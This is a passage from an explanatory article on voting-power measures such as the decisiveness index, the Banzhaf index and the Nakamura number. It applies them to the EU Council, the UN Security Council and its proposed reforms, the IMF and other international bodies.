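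Which model suits a given council is partly an empirical question. Leech considers homogeneity appropriate where members judge proposals by a common set of values, and the Banzhaf index appropriate where they act separately. He also points out that homogeneity needs the stronger assumption, because p must be uniformly distributed, while independence requires only that p average 1/2. Holler (2001), in a reply also called *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defends using random orderings of members to represent preferences behind a veil of ignorance. Those orderings lead to the Shapley–Shubik index, so a veil of ignorance alone does not require modelling votes as coin tosses.

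Researchers sometimes combine the two models without saying so. Petróczy and Csató measure the power of EU member states by the Shapley–Shubik index and the Council's power to act by δ. If both figures are read as probabilities, the first assumes that members vote with a shared p, and the second that they toss separate coins. Reading the Shapley–Shubik index as a share of a prize removes the conflict, but then the two figures measure different kinds of power.

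The truth may often lie between the two, judging by a model in which members have policy positions. Bernard Steunenberg and two co-authors proposed a measure in 1999 in which each member compares the proposal with the status quo and votes for whichever is closer to the policy it prefers. Felsenthal and Machover prove that this measure equals the Banzhaf index times a constant if all the positions are random, independent and uniform on a perfectly symmetric space, such as a circle. Each member then votes yes with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

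Positions on a left-right line lack this symmetry. If the status quo is at one extreme and the proposal is in the centre, most members prefer the proposal, so their votes tend to agree even though they chose their positions independently. If the members' positions, the status quo and the proposal are all drawn independently and uniformly from the line, a three-member body that requires unanimity passes 3/16 (18.75%) of proposals, halfway between 12.5% for independent coin tosses and 25% under homogeneity.

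### Any pattern of votes

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, drop all these restrictions. Their model takes a voting rule and a probability for every possible coalition of yes voters. The probabilities can be any that add up to 1. The chance of passage is the sum of the probabilities of the winning coalitions. Fair coins, leanings, a shared p, alliances and feuds are all special cases.

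| How the three members vote | Unanimity | Committee [5; 4, 2, 1] | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fair coins | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Random positions on a line | 18.8% | 39.6% | 50% |
| One shared p | 25% | 41.7% | 50% |
| Members 2 and 1 share p, member 4 has 1 − p | 8.3% | 25% | 50% |
| All always vote alike, yes half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A decisive rule has a 1/2 chance of passage whenever opposite coalitions are equally likely, however correlated the votes are. Majority of three is decisive, and all five rows meet this condition, so the majority column never changes. Under strict rules the chance of passage varies widely. It rises when members tend to agree and falls when important members tend to oppose each other.

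Several formulas linking δ to individual members' power also assume fair coin tosses. The Banzhaf index equals 2 × prevent × δ only because each member votes yes half the time. If three members under unanimity each vote yes with probability 0.7, each has a power to prevent of 1, the chance of passage is 0.343, and each member's chance of being critical is 0.49. The factor is then 1/0.7 instead of 2.

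*Success versus decisiveness* proves a similar result for success, the probability that a member gets the outcome it voted for. With fair coins, success is halfway between the Banzhaf index and 1. No other distribution gives this relation for every rule. Member 2 of the committee, for example, has a Banzhaf index of 1/4 and succeeds with probability 5/8. A member who votes yes succeeds with probability δ plus half its Banzhaf index, and one who votes no succeeds with probability 1 − δ plus half its Banzhaf index. This too holds for every rule only with fair coins. For member 2, the two probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4. A higher δ thus helps members who want change and hurts those who want to prevent it, which the Banzhaf index alone does not show.

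If votes are not independent coin tosses, even the ranking of members can depend on the measure used. In *Similarities and differences between success and decisiveness*, Freixas Bosch and Pons Vallès work out the conditions on the probabilities under which ranking members by success gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being critical.

With this freedom to choose probabilities, figures are no longer always comparable. The three columns still have the same order in every row, apart from ties, because every coalition that wins under unanimity also wins under the committee's rule, and every coalition that wins under the committee's rule also wins under majority. But if each of two rules has a winning coalition that loses under the other, either rule can come out ahead if the coalition that wins only under that rule is made likely enough. Separate coins and a shared p at least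 give a standard way to compare bodies of different sizes, because leaving out a member does not change how the rest vote.

Estimating the probabilities from past votes avoids arbitrary choices, but a council of 27 has far too many possible coalitions for any voting record to show how likely each one is. The researcher therefore needs a simpler model of who votes with whom. Felsenthal and Machover note that results from models with policy positions depend crucially on the chosen space and distribution, and that choosing them is "by no means an easy matter".

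Past votes also depend on the rule in force at the time. If ministers drop texts that cannot reach a 65% quota, the record contains few failures. Applying probabilities estimated from that record to a 75% quota would ignore the amendments that ministers would make to win the extra votes.

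## Does a high index mean easy agreement or unstable decisions?

Petróczy and Csató find quotas that would more than double the Council's decisiveness index, but they don't claim that a higher index is better. They expect agreement to be easier when more coalitions win, because a given set of countries is then less likely to have a veto. They also warn that decisions might be less stable, because countries can form a winning coalition in more ways.

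The point about vetoes is exact if the set of countries is random. The δ values of a rule and its dual add to 1, so the share of groups that can block is 1 − δ. In a nine-member body, half of all groups can block a proposal that needs five votes, and 74.6% can block one that needs six.

Even so, a higher δ doesn't always make agreement easier. The committee [5; 4, 2, 1] has a δ of 37.5%, while a body of five equal members that needs four votes has only 18.8%. But the committee can't act if the member with weight 4 always refuses. The five-member body can still act if one member always refuses, though its δ drops to 6.3%.

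Whether a high δ makes decisions unstable depends on what "unstable" means. A body might make contradictory decisions, cycle among several options in its votes, or repeatedly reverse its decisions.

### Contradictory decisions

In *Bounds for the Nakamura Number*, Freixas and Kurz (2017) describe the danger as endless switching between two variants of a proposal. The three-member committee at quota 3, for example, could keep approving and cancelling the grant. Only improper rules allow such switching.

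A weighted rule is improper only if δ is above 1/2, so lowering the quota to raise δ from 5% to 45% adds no risk of contradiction. Other rules can be improper at a low δ. Suppose a club has two sections of five members, and either section can act for the whole club if its members are unanimous. Only 63 of the 1,024 coalitions win, so δ is 6.2%, yet the sections can overturn each other's decisions indefinitely. A ten-member body that needs six votes has a δ of 37.7% and cannot contradict itself in this way.

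### Going round in circles

Suppose three members choose by majority among options x, y and z. From best to worst, one member ranks them x, y, z, another y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two members prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever option the committee adopts, two members would vote to replace it with the same alternative. This cannot happen under a dictator, because a single consistent ranking contains no cycle. Both rules have a δ of 1/2, so we cannot tell from δ alone whether a body's decisions can cycle.

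Voting cycles become possible once there are at least as many options as the Nakamura number, the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. The number is named after the Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, who published the result behind it in 1979.

Each step of a cycle needs a winning coalition whose members all prefer the new option to the old one. If one member belonged to all of these coalitions, that member would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is inconsistent. A cycle among k options therefore needs k winning coalitions with no common member. Conversely, if k such coalitions exist, every member is missing from at least one of them, so each member can have a consistent ranking that supports all the other steps. Together these rankings produce a cycle.

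If a veto member exists, that member belongs to every winning coalition, so the Nakamura number is infinite and cycles are impossible. Freixas and Kurz note that without a veto member, the number is 2 for every improper rule and 3 for every decisive rule. If each of n members has one vote and a proposal needs q votes, a winning coalition leaves out at most n − q members. The Nakamura number is therefore n/(n − q), rounded up, because it takes that many coalitions to leave everyone out at least once.

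| Votes needed out of 27 | δ | Nakamura number |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50% | 3 |
| 16 | 22.1% | 3 |
| 18 | 6.1% | 3 |
| 19 | 2.6% | 4 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 21 | 0.3% | 5 |
| 24 | 0.0025% | 9 |
| 26 | 0.00002% | 27 |
| 27 | 0.0000007% | infinite |

In a body of 27 members, raising the quota from 14 votes to 18 removes about seven eighths of the winning coalitions, but cycles among three options remain possible until the quota reaches 19. The size of the body also matters. Four members who need three votes have a δ of 31.3% and a Nakamura number of 4, so they are more able to act and better protected against cycles than 27 members who need 18 votes.

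Freixas and Kurz prove that a weighted rule's Nakamura number is at least 1/(1 − q), rounded up, where q is the quota as a share of the total weight. Any quota above two thirds therefore rules out cycles among three options, whatever the size of the body. The EU Council's Nakamura number was 4 in both 1958 and 1995, although its δ fell by almost two thirds in between. In 1995 a proposal could pass with up to 25 of the 87 votes against it, and it takes four such outvoted groups to include all 15 members.

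A high δ limits a body's protection against cycles. A theorem that Brace and Daykin proved in 1971 implies that a rule with no veto member and a Nakamura number of k has a δ of at most (k + 1)/2^k. For k = 4, the limit is 5/16, or 31.3%. A body with a higher δ and no veto member can therefore have cycles among three options. This result is the clearest support for the suspicion that a high index means instability.

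However, the Nakamura number shows whether a cycle is possible, not how likely it is. If 27 members rank three options at random, simple majority produces a cycle about 8.5% of the time. With a quota of 18, a cycle requires exactly nine members to hold each of the three rankings in the example, or each of their reverse rankings, which happens about once in two billion times. The fall in δ from 50% to 6.1% is therefore a better guide to the likelihood of a cycle than the unchanged Nakamura number.

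Stability also depends on the kind of decision. If the options differ along a single line, such as more or less spending, and members prefer options closer to their own favourite, no proper rule can produce a cycle. The political scientist Norman Schofield showed in 1984 that with more dimensions, the Nakamura number must be larger to guarantee stability. The worst case is dividing a sum of money, because the number of possible divisions is unlimited. Even if 26 of 27 members must agree, 26 of them can always take the share of a member who receives something and divide it among themselves. A rule can prevent this only if it gives at least one member a veto.

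### How long decisions last

Suppose a body votes repeatedly on whether to replace its current policy with a rival one, and each member decides by a new coin toss every time. Each proposal to switch passes with probability δ, so a policy lasts 1/δ votes on average, which is two votes when δ is 50% and about 16 when it is 6.1%. Under this assumption, a high index does mean short-lived decisions.

Real members mostly keep their opinions from one vote to the next. Suppose each member votes by coin toss the first time, then has a 10% chance of switching sides before the second vote. A dictator reverses the first decision 10% of the time, and a majority of three reverses it 13.6% of the time. A large body under simple majority reverses it about 20% of the time, because many of its votes are close enough for a few switches to change the result. All these rules have a δ of 1/2, so δ does not determine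 how often decisions are reversed either.

Strict quotas make past decisions very hard to reverse. Suppose 27 members pass a law by 14 votes to 13 under simple majority. With the same 10% chance of each member changing sides, the opponents have enough votes to repeal it at the next vote 39% of the time. If the body needs 18 votes and passes a law with exactly 18, the nine opponents need nine more votes to repeal it, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000.

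This protection also covers mistakes, since ten members can keep a law that the other 17 want to abolish. But if the law has an expiry date, the same quota of 18 makes it hard to keep, because the body must vote to renew it. A low δ therefore stabilises whatever happens when the body does nothing.

### Decision costs and external costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule people would choose before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they weigh two costs that a voting rule imposes on a single person.

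External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions made by others. They are highest when any one member can act for the group. For example, if every resident could order road repairs at public expense, each would pay only a fraction of the cost and would order too many. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they are zero under unanimity because any member can block a decision.

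Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. At low quotas the group can replace anyone who asks too much, but near unanimity it no longer can. Under unanimity each member can try to claim the whole gain in return for consent. A rational person chooses the quota that minimizes the sum of the two costs, which depends on the subject. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and lower quotas for most public services.

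The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) describes the same trade-off for a single voter. When a rule makes proposals easier to pass, others are less able to block what the voter wants but more able to pass what the voter opposes. In the coin-toss model, a member with Banzhaf index B has a ½(δ − B/2) chance of voting no on a proposal that passes and a ½(1 − δ − B/2) chance of voting yes on one that fails.

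| Votes needed out of 27 | δ | Passes against a member's vote | Fails despite a member's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 16 | 22.1% | 8.2% | 36.1% |
| 18 | 6.1% | 1.9% | 45.8% |
| 21 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 49.8% |
| 27 | almost 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

As the quota rises, proposals that a member opposes pass less often, but proposals the member favours fail more often. Suppose the first outcome hurts a member c times as much as the second. If s of n members favour a proposal, passing it helps s people and hurts n − s. Someone equally likely to be any of the members therefore wants it to pass if s is greater than c(n − s), which means the share in favour must exceed c/(1 + c). This gives a simple majority if c is 1, two thirds if c is 2, and three quarters if c is 3.

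The result does not depend on the size of the body or on how likely each split of votes is. If c is 2, bodies of nine and 99 members should both require a quota of about two thirds, although this makes δ 25.4% in the smaller body and 0.06% in the larger. A low δ in a large body can therefore be what its members would choose, and aiming for the same δ in both bodies would be a mistake. This calculation leaves out bargaining costs, which are a reason to choose a lower quota.

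Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about simple majority and challenge its defenders to show that one of the cost curves bends sharply at one half. The risk of contradictory decisions creates such a bend. If 13 of 27 members can act, another 13 can undo what they did, but if 14 are required, the remaining members are too few to do so. There is no such bend for decisions that nobody can reverse.

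On other points, δ fits their theory less well. It correctly ranks the rule that lets anyone act alone as riskier for an ordinary person than a dictatorship. But a dictatorship has the same δ as a nine-member body that decides by majority, although a dictator's subject is overruled in 25% of votes and a member of the nine-member body in 18.2%. δ also hardly changes where the theory predicts the largest effect on bargaining. Lowering the quota from 27 votes to 26 adds only 27 winning coalitions out of 134 million possible ones, but no member can then hold out alone.

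Buchanan and Tullock also warn that their argument has little relevance to a society with permanent, predictable coalitions where one coalition has a clear advantage. If five of nine members always vote as a bloc, each of the other four is overruled a quarter of the time, just as they would be under a dictator.

Being overruled can be a small annoyance or a disaster, and δ counts both equally. Winer, Tridimas and Hettich (2010), in *Social Welfare and Coercion in Public Finance*, propose measuring the severity by comparing a person's actual well-being with what it would be if that person could choose the amount of a public good while paying the same share of its cost. Their example is a group that shares a room and a thermostat, where some people will always be too hot or too cold.

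### Wicksell's case for unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued for near-unanimity in an 1896 treatise on just taxation. He wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it (Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*). If a project's benefits exceed its cost, some division of the cost will leave everyone better off. If nobody can find a division that all accept, Wicksell took that as proof that the project is not worth its cost.

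Suppose nine people consider a project that costs 90. Five of them value it at 16 each and the other four at 4 each, so it is worth 96 in total. With equal taxes of 10, the project passes five to four under majority rule but fails under unanimity. If the five pay 15 each and the four pay 3.75 each, everyone gains and the vote is unanimous. Now suppose the five value it at only 14 each. The total value is 86, less than the cost, but the majority still passes it with equal taxes. It fails under unanimity because no division of the cost can satisfy everyone.

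δ cannot register this, because it treats each proposal as fixed, and it takes its lowest value under unanimity. Wicksell, by contrast, expected his rule to expand the activities of the state, since people would stop opposing useful projects once they knew that they would never pay more than they had agreed to. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar point in *The Rule of Unanimity*. If smoke from a factory does more damage than it would cost to prevent, the neighbours can pay for the equipment, and both they and the owners will agree. Only the cost of reaching such deals gives a rational person a reason to depart from unanimity.

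Filoso (2026) notes in *The Impossible Unanimity* that under a unanimity rule, one refusal can block what nearly everyone wants, and a veto invites blackmail. Wicksell therefore settled for large qualified majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths. In a body of 27, seven eighths means 24 votes. Filoso also points out a problem that lower quotas do not solve. Wicksell thought taxation by consent is just only if the initial distribution of wealth is just, but the rich would never consent to the redistribution needed to get there.

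In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae rejects the ideal altogether, arguing that people cannot escape vulnerability to the authority of others. The last row of the table supports him. Under unanimity nobody is outvoted, but almost every proposal that a member supports fails because someone else refuses. Buchanan and Tullock account for this loss by counting failed bargains as decision costs. But treating the external costs of unanimity as zero makes the rule look safer than it is for anyone the status quo serves badly.

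### Being part of the decision

A government that gives up its veto risks being left out of decisions. König and Bräuninger, in *Decisiveness and Inclusiveness*, measure this risk by a member's inclusiveness, the share of winning coalitions that contain the member. They use "decisiveness" for the Shapley–Shubik index. Inclusiveness is 1 for a veto member and 1/2 for a member whose vote never matters, because such a member is in half of the winning coalitions by chance.

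Inclusiveness contains the same information as Coleman's power to prevent action. Take the winning coalitions that contain a member and subtract those that do not. The difference is the member's number of swings, so

inclusiveness = ½ × (1 + power to prevent).

In the committee [5; 4, 2, 1], member 2 has a power to prevent of 1/3 and belongs to two of the three winning coalitions.

König and Bräuninger argue that governments accept the risk of exclusion only if they expect larger gains from future laws. Simple majority gives a body more power to act, while unanimity favours the status quo. They report that the share of voting provisions requiring unanimity fell from 51% under the Treaty of Rome to 45% after the Single European Act of 1987 and 38% under the Maastricht Treaty. The share rose in a few areas, such as economic and social cohesion.

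Raising the quota can reduce δ much more than it increases inclusiveness. Among 27 equal members, raising it from 14 votes to 18 increases each member's inclusiveness from 57.7% to 69.1% but reduces δ from 50% to 6.1%. With unequal weights, a higher quota can even reduce a member's inclusiveness. When the committee's quota rises from 5 to 6, δ falls from 37.5% to 25%, and member 1's inclusiveness falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because its vote can no longer help member 4 reach the quota.

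### Veto players and the distance between them

George Tsebelis, a critic of power indices in the EU debate, offers another account of stability in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. He argues that policy is more stable when there are more veto players and when their preferences differ more. Additional veto members also lower the cap on δ, so both approaches imply that vetoes protect the status quo.

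How easily members can agree depends on their preferences, which the index δ ignores. Suppose a body has three members, each with a veto, so that δ is 1/8 whatever they prefer. Policies lie on a scale from 0 to 10, current policy is 0, and each member prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. If the members' ideals are 4, 5 and 6, all of them prefer any policy between 0 and 8 to the current one. If their ideals are 1, 5 and 9, they agree only on policies between 0 and 2. If current policy is 5 instead, the same members cannot agree on any change.

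Adding a fourth veto member whose ideal is 5 cuts δ in half, to 1/16. But the same changes remain possible, because whenever the members with the lowest and highest ideals both favour a change, a member between them does too. δ therefore overstates the effect of additional vetoes if the new members hold moderate views. Tsebelis's method, however, requires knowing what the members want, and people drafting a constitution do not know that for the decades ahead.

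Anthony McGann and Michael Latner argued in 2013 that the record of consensus democracies does not confirm the prediction that systems with many veto players are inflexible. Tsebelis himself sees drawbacks in stable policy. A government that cannot change policy may fall, and he argues that in presidential systems the regime itself may be at risk.

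## What does the index show about the Security Council, the IMF and other world bodies?

States that set up an international body usually give it a strict voting rule, so its δ is low. The UN Security Council is the most famous example, and it is small enough that its δ can be calculated by hand.

### Counting the Security Council

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto any decision except procedural ones. The UN General Assembly elects the other members to two-year terms.

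The Council began with 11 members. A resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so at least two of the six elected members had to agree. Of the 2^6 = 64 coalitions of elected members, only the empty one and the six with a single member were too small. That left 57 winning coalitions out of 2^11 = 2,048, so δ was 2.8%.

In 1965 an amendment to the UN Charter added four elected seats and raised the requirement to nine votes, so at least four of the ten elected members now have to agree. These ten can form 1,024 coalitions, of which 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have fewer than four members. The other 848 win when all five permanent members join them, so 848 of the Council's 32,768 coalitions win, and δ is 2.6%.

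Coleman concluded that the Council was nearly immobilised from the start and that enlargement reduced its power further. The counts support both conclusions, but the reduction is small. δ is the chance that all five permanent members vote yes (1/32) times the chance that enough elected members do. Enlargement lowered the chance of enough elected votes from 57/64 (89%) to 848/1,024 (83%), partly because seven of the ten elected members can now block a resolution, where it used to take five of six.

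| | 11 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions | 57 of 2,048 | 848 of 32,768 |
| δ | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| δ with the same number of votes but no vetoes | 27.4% | 30.4% |
| Power to prevent of an elected member | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Power to initiate of a permanent member | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Chance of passage under homogeneity | 16.54% | 16.49% |

The third row also gives δ for procedural matters, on which nobody has a veto. Enlarging the Council made it more able to act on these matters, because nine of 15 is a smaller share than seven of 11. On other matters, the vetoes cut δ to about a twelfth of what it would be without them. With five veto members, δ cannot exceed 3.1%, however many elected seats the Council has.

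The last row uses the homogeneity model, in which all members share one unknown probability of voting yes. Under this model, the five permanent members all vote yes one time in six, which raises the cap from 3.1% to 16.7%. Both versions of the Council come very close to that cap.

Under this model, enlargement lowers the chance of passage by 0.3%, compared with 7% under coin-toss voting. Most of the decline Coleman found therefore depends on assuming that members vote independently, though the vetoes matter under both models.

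### Abstentions are not vetoes

These counts treat an abstention as a no. This makes no difference for elected members, because neither adds to the nine yes votes a resolution needs. But it is wrong for permanent members, because the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when one of them abstains, even though the Charter requires their "concurring votes". The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote yes and no permanent member votes no.

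Suppose each of the Security Council's 15 members votes yes, votes no or abstains with probability 1/3. The members can vote in 3^15 = 14,348,907 ways. If all five permanent members vote yes, at least four elected members must also vote yes to pass a resolution, which can happen in 26,025 ways. Each abstention by a permanent member raises the number of elected members needed by one. Counting every case from zero to five such abstentions gives 146,796 ways to pass a resolution, or 1.0% of the total. If an abstention by a permanent member blocked a resolution, only the first 26,025 ways would count, or 0.18%.

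The 1.0% is lower than the 2.6% from the ordinary count because each member now votes yes only a third of the time, so an average vote has five members in favour, four short of the nine required. To isolate the effect of abstention, we can keep every member's probability of voting yes at 1/2 and change only what permanent members do when they don't vote yes.

| When a permanent member does not vote yes, it | Chance of passage |
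|---|---|
| always votes no | 2.6% |
| votes no half the time and abstains half the time | 11.1% |
| votes no a quarter of the time and abstains otherwise | 19.1% |
| always abstains | 30.4% |

The chance of passage therefore depends heavily on how often permanent members let through resolutions they dislike. This is a matter of diplomacy and cannot be determined from the Charter. The 3.1% cap applies only in the first row.

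### Plans for a larger Council

The G4 (Brazil, Germany, India and Japan) want more permanent and more elected seats, according to Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026). Under the model India presented for the group in 2024, the Council would have 25 or 26 members, including six new permanent members. The rival group Uniting for Consensus, which includes Pakistan, wants only elected seats, some with longer terms, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026).

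Take a Council of 25 and assume that it keeps today's three-fifths requirement, so that a resolution needs 15 votes.

| Council | Members with a veto | Votes needed | δ | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 15 members | 5 | 9 | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| 25 members, no new vetoes | 5 | 15 | 1.8% | 16.3% |
| 25 members, six new vetoes | 11 | 15 | 0.05% | 8.3% |

Without new vetoes, δ falls to 1.8%, because ten of the 20 members without a veto have to agree. If 14 votes were required, δ would be 2.3%. Both figures hold whether the ten new members are permanent or elected, since their votes count equally. The two groups disagree about who sits on the Council and for how long, and δ measures neither.

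According to Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026), India told the General Assembly in October that new permanent members without a veto would form an inferior category. Giving all six new permanent members a veto would cut δ to about a fortieth of its value without those vetoes. Even under homogeneity, the chance of passage would halve.

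A reform that made the Council much more able to act would have to weaken the existing vetoes. If it took two permanent members to block a resolution and the membership stayed the same, 4,038 of the 32,768 possible coalitions would win. δ would then be 12.3%, nearly five times the present figure.

Any of these reforms needs a Charter amendment. Two thirds of the UN's members must adopt it, and two thirds, including all five permanent members, must ratify it. Yokota (2026), in *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, stresses that broad political support does not remove the need for all five to ratify. With 193 members, ratification needs 129 states including the five. If every member decided by tossing a coin, ratification would succeed about once in 4.4 million attempts.

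Yet the amendment that enlarged the Council passed this test in under two years. China was the only permanent member to vote for it when the General Assembly adopted it in December 1963, but all five had ratified it by the end of August 1965. The governments changed their minds after seeing how many others wanted the change, an influence the index leaves out because it models votes as independent coin tosses.

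No such shift is visible now. In July 2026 the General Assembly carried the reform talks over to its next session, as Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026) reports. In October China's envoy rejected "artificial timelines" and any hasty adoption of a single model, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

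### Keynes and the American veto in the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. Its members have votes roughly in proportion to their quotas, the sums they contribute. In the negotiations that created the IMF in the 1940s, the United States expected to hold 33% of the votes and proposed that major decisions should need four fifths, which would have let it block any of them alone.

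John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected. According to Leech, he preferred a simple majority on all matters, with every effort made to reach consensus and avoid formal votes. He had two arguments against the four-fifths rule.

Keynes argued that a veto for the largest member is also a veto for any small group with more than a fifth of the votes. He told the House of Lords that the gold-producing countries might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar, even when far too much gold was flowing in. He also argued, in a letter to the economist Jacob Viner, that the four-fifths rule would limit American power to make changes "as much as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes".

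Leech points out that this is Coleman's distinction between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, drawn nearly three decades before the 1971 version of Coleman's paper. The Americans accepted less power to initiate action because they did not trust the new institutions, and their view prevailed.

The IMF's strictest majority is now 85% of the votes. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2020), the United States had 16.52%, only about 1.5 percentage points more than it needs to block a decision that requires this majority. Keynes's first argument still applies, since Japan, China and Germany together have about 17.5% and can also block such a decision. Most IMF decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast, for which δ is close to one half.

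Leech calculated Coleman's indices and the Banzhaf index for the IMF's five largest members at every required majority from 50% to 100%. As the required majority rises, the power of all five falls, including that of the United States. At 85%, every measure is close to zero except the United States' power to prevent action, which is 1.

If the United States votes yes, the other members must still supply about 68.5 points of the 83.5 they hold, or 82% of their votes. With members' approximate current shares, δ is a few chances in a million. The American power to initiate is almost equal to δ, because for a member with a veto it is δ/(1 − δ). Leech also found that the United States would remain dominant under a lower majority that made the Fund more able to act. By this measure, the United States gave up much influence to keep a veto it might seldom need.

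In December 2023, the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) explains. No increase takes effect until members with at least 85% of all quotas have consented (IMF, 2025). By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. The United States has about 17.4% of the quotas, so the other members together have only about 82.6% and cannot bring the increase into effect without it.

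The US Treasury says it wants Congress to approve the increase, which would leave vote shares unchanged and the American veto intact, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. But the journalist Lawder reported that the spending bill Congress passed in early March 2026 left it out. In May, the IMF was still extending the deadline for members to consent, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

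The Fund therefore also needs the approval of the US Congress. A calculation that treats each country's vote as one coin toss leaves this out and overstates the chance of passage. It also leaves out a practice that raises that chance. According to the Bretton Woods Project, the Executive Board normally works by consensus and seldom votes. Staff find out what the large members will accept before proposals reach the Board, so most of what it considers passes.

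### Lane's comparison of world bodies

*International Organisation Analysed with the Power Index Method* (Lane, 2005) lists the decisiveness index, δ, for a range of institutions but mostly leaves out the number of members and the majority used to calculate it. The right-hand column below gives rules that reproduce the paper's figures. These rules describe the bodies as they were around 2005, and several have since grown.

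| Body | δ in 2005 | Rule that gives this value |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | 50% | majority of 18, with a casting vote for the president |
| International Monetary Fund | 5.3% | 70% of the votes on a 24-seat Executive Board |
| Security Council | 2.6% | 9 of 15, with five vetoes |
| Security Council enlarged to 24 | 2.1% | 14 of 24, with five vetoes |
| International Whaling Commission | 0.024% | 37 of 49 (gives 0.023%) |
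| World Trade Organization | 0.0021% | 98 of 146 |
| International Labour Organization | 0.00065% | 116 of 174 |

The casting vote matters at the European Central Bank. Without it, nine votes against nine would decide nothing, and δ would be 40.7%.

Lane's figure of 5.3% for the decisiveness of the IMF probably covers only one body, the executive board, and one type of decision, those that need a 70% majority. He gives the United States a power to prevent of 0.989. A veto would make it 1, so he cannot be using the 85% majority, under which the United States has a veto. He also gives Equatorial Guinea more than a quarter of the United Kingdom's power, although it had less than a hundredth of the British votes. The likely explanation is that his members are the Fund's executive directors, one of whom came from Equatorial Guinea and voted for a large group of African countries. A 70% majority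 on that board, which the Fund uses for some financial decisions, gives a δ of about 5%. The IMF's δ is near 50% for routine matters and close to zero for constitutional ones.

The figures for the two largest bodies also rest on simplifications. The World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus, and if that meant unanimity, its δ would be 2^-146, effectively zero. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote individually. With four times as many independent voters, the chance of a two-thirds majority would be far smaller than Lane's figure.

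Lane concludes that the Security Council, the World Trade Organization, the International Labour Organization and the Whaling Commission can act only when their members largely agree, and are likely to become paralysed. He advises states to avoid rules with an extremely low δ, which lead to the "decision inertia trap". He recommends a qualified majority with very unequal weights, because the IMF combines some capacity to act with strong blocking power for its largest members. He considers simple majority probably too radical for states.

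The table does not fully support the advice about weights. The IMF's board had 24 seats and the World Trade Organization had 146 members. If those 24 directors had one vote each and needed 17 votes to act, δ would be 3.2%, compared with 5.3% for the weighted board and 0.002% for the World Trade Organization. Most of the gap between the two bodies therefore comes from letting a small board decide for the whole membership, and weighted votes add comparatively little.

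Simple majority gives members the highest Banzhaf index, yet few of these bodies use it, so Lane also infers that states care more about blocking than about acting. This seems right for the Americans in the 1940s, but it is less certain in general, because the members of a large body may have good reason to choose a two-thirds rule despite its tiny δ.

### Do strict rules go with fewer decisions?

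If δ described how bodies act in practice, those with a low δ would make few decisions. Sommerer and Tallberg (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, provide data for a rough test. They counted the decisions that the main body of each of 20 international organisations adopted each year from 1980 to 2015. The sample includes global bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization and regional ones such as the African Union. It is limited to organisations whose main body issues separate decisions rather than one communiqué per meeting.

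The Arab Maghreb Union adopted ten decisions in its whole existence, the Whaling Commission about a dozen a year, and the European Union some 800 a year during the 1980s. Sommerer and Tallberg related the yearly number of decisions to how many members each organisation had, how far their preferences differed, and whether it decided by majority or by unanimity (including consensus). They measured differences in preferences mainly by how similarly the members voted in the UN General Assembly. They also took account of the organisation's budget, its media coverage and the presence of a major power.

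Organisations with more members adopted fewer decisions, by roughly 1% for each additional member. Output was also more likely to drop in the years after new members joined, and the largest drops tended to come two years later. These findings match the direction of δ, which falls as a body grows.

The evidence on the voting rule is much weaker, and Sommerer and Tallberg found no clear separate effect of it. When they compared organisations directly, those that required unanimity adopted less than half as many decisions as the others. When they added a separate constant for each organisation, to absorb lasting differences such as the breadth of its mandate, unanimity was instead associated with many more decisions. That effect was no longer significant when they allowed it to vary with the number of members or their preferences.

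This is not surprising, because the study had no data on how voting rules changed over time. When an organisation's recorded rule never changes, the rule's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the organisation's other permanent features. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the idea that strict rules reduce output.

Its findings on how size and voting rule combine are more informative. Additional members reduced output under majority voting, but this effect disappeared under unanimity. Coin-toss voting would produce the opposite pattern, because each new member halves δ under unanimity and hardly changes it under simple majority. Sommerer and Tallberg suggest that a large majority is hard work to organise. The effort of assembling support, which δ leaves out, may matter more than the number of coalitions that could pass a decision.

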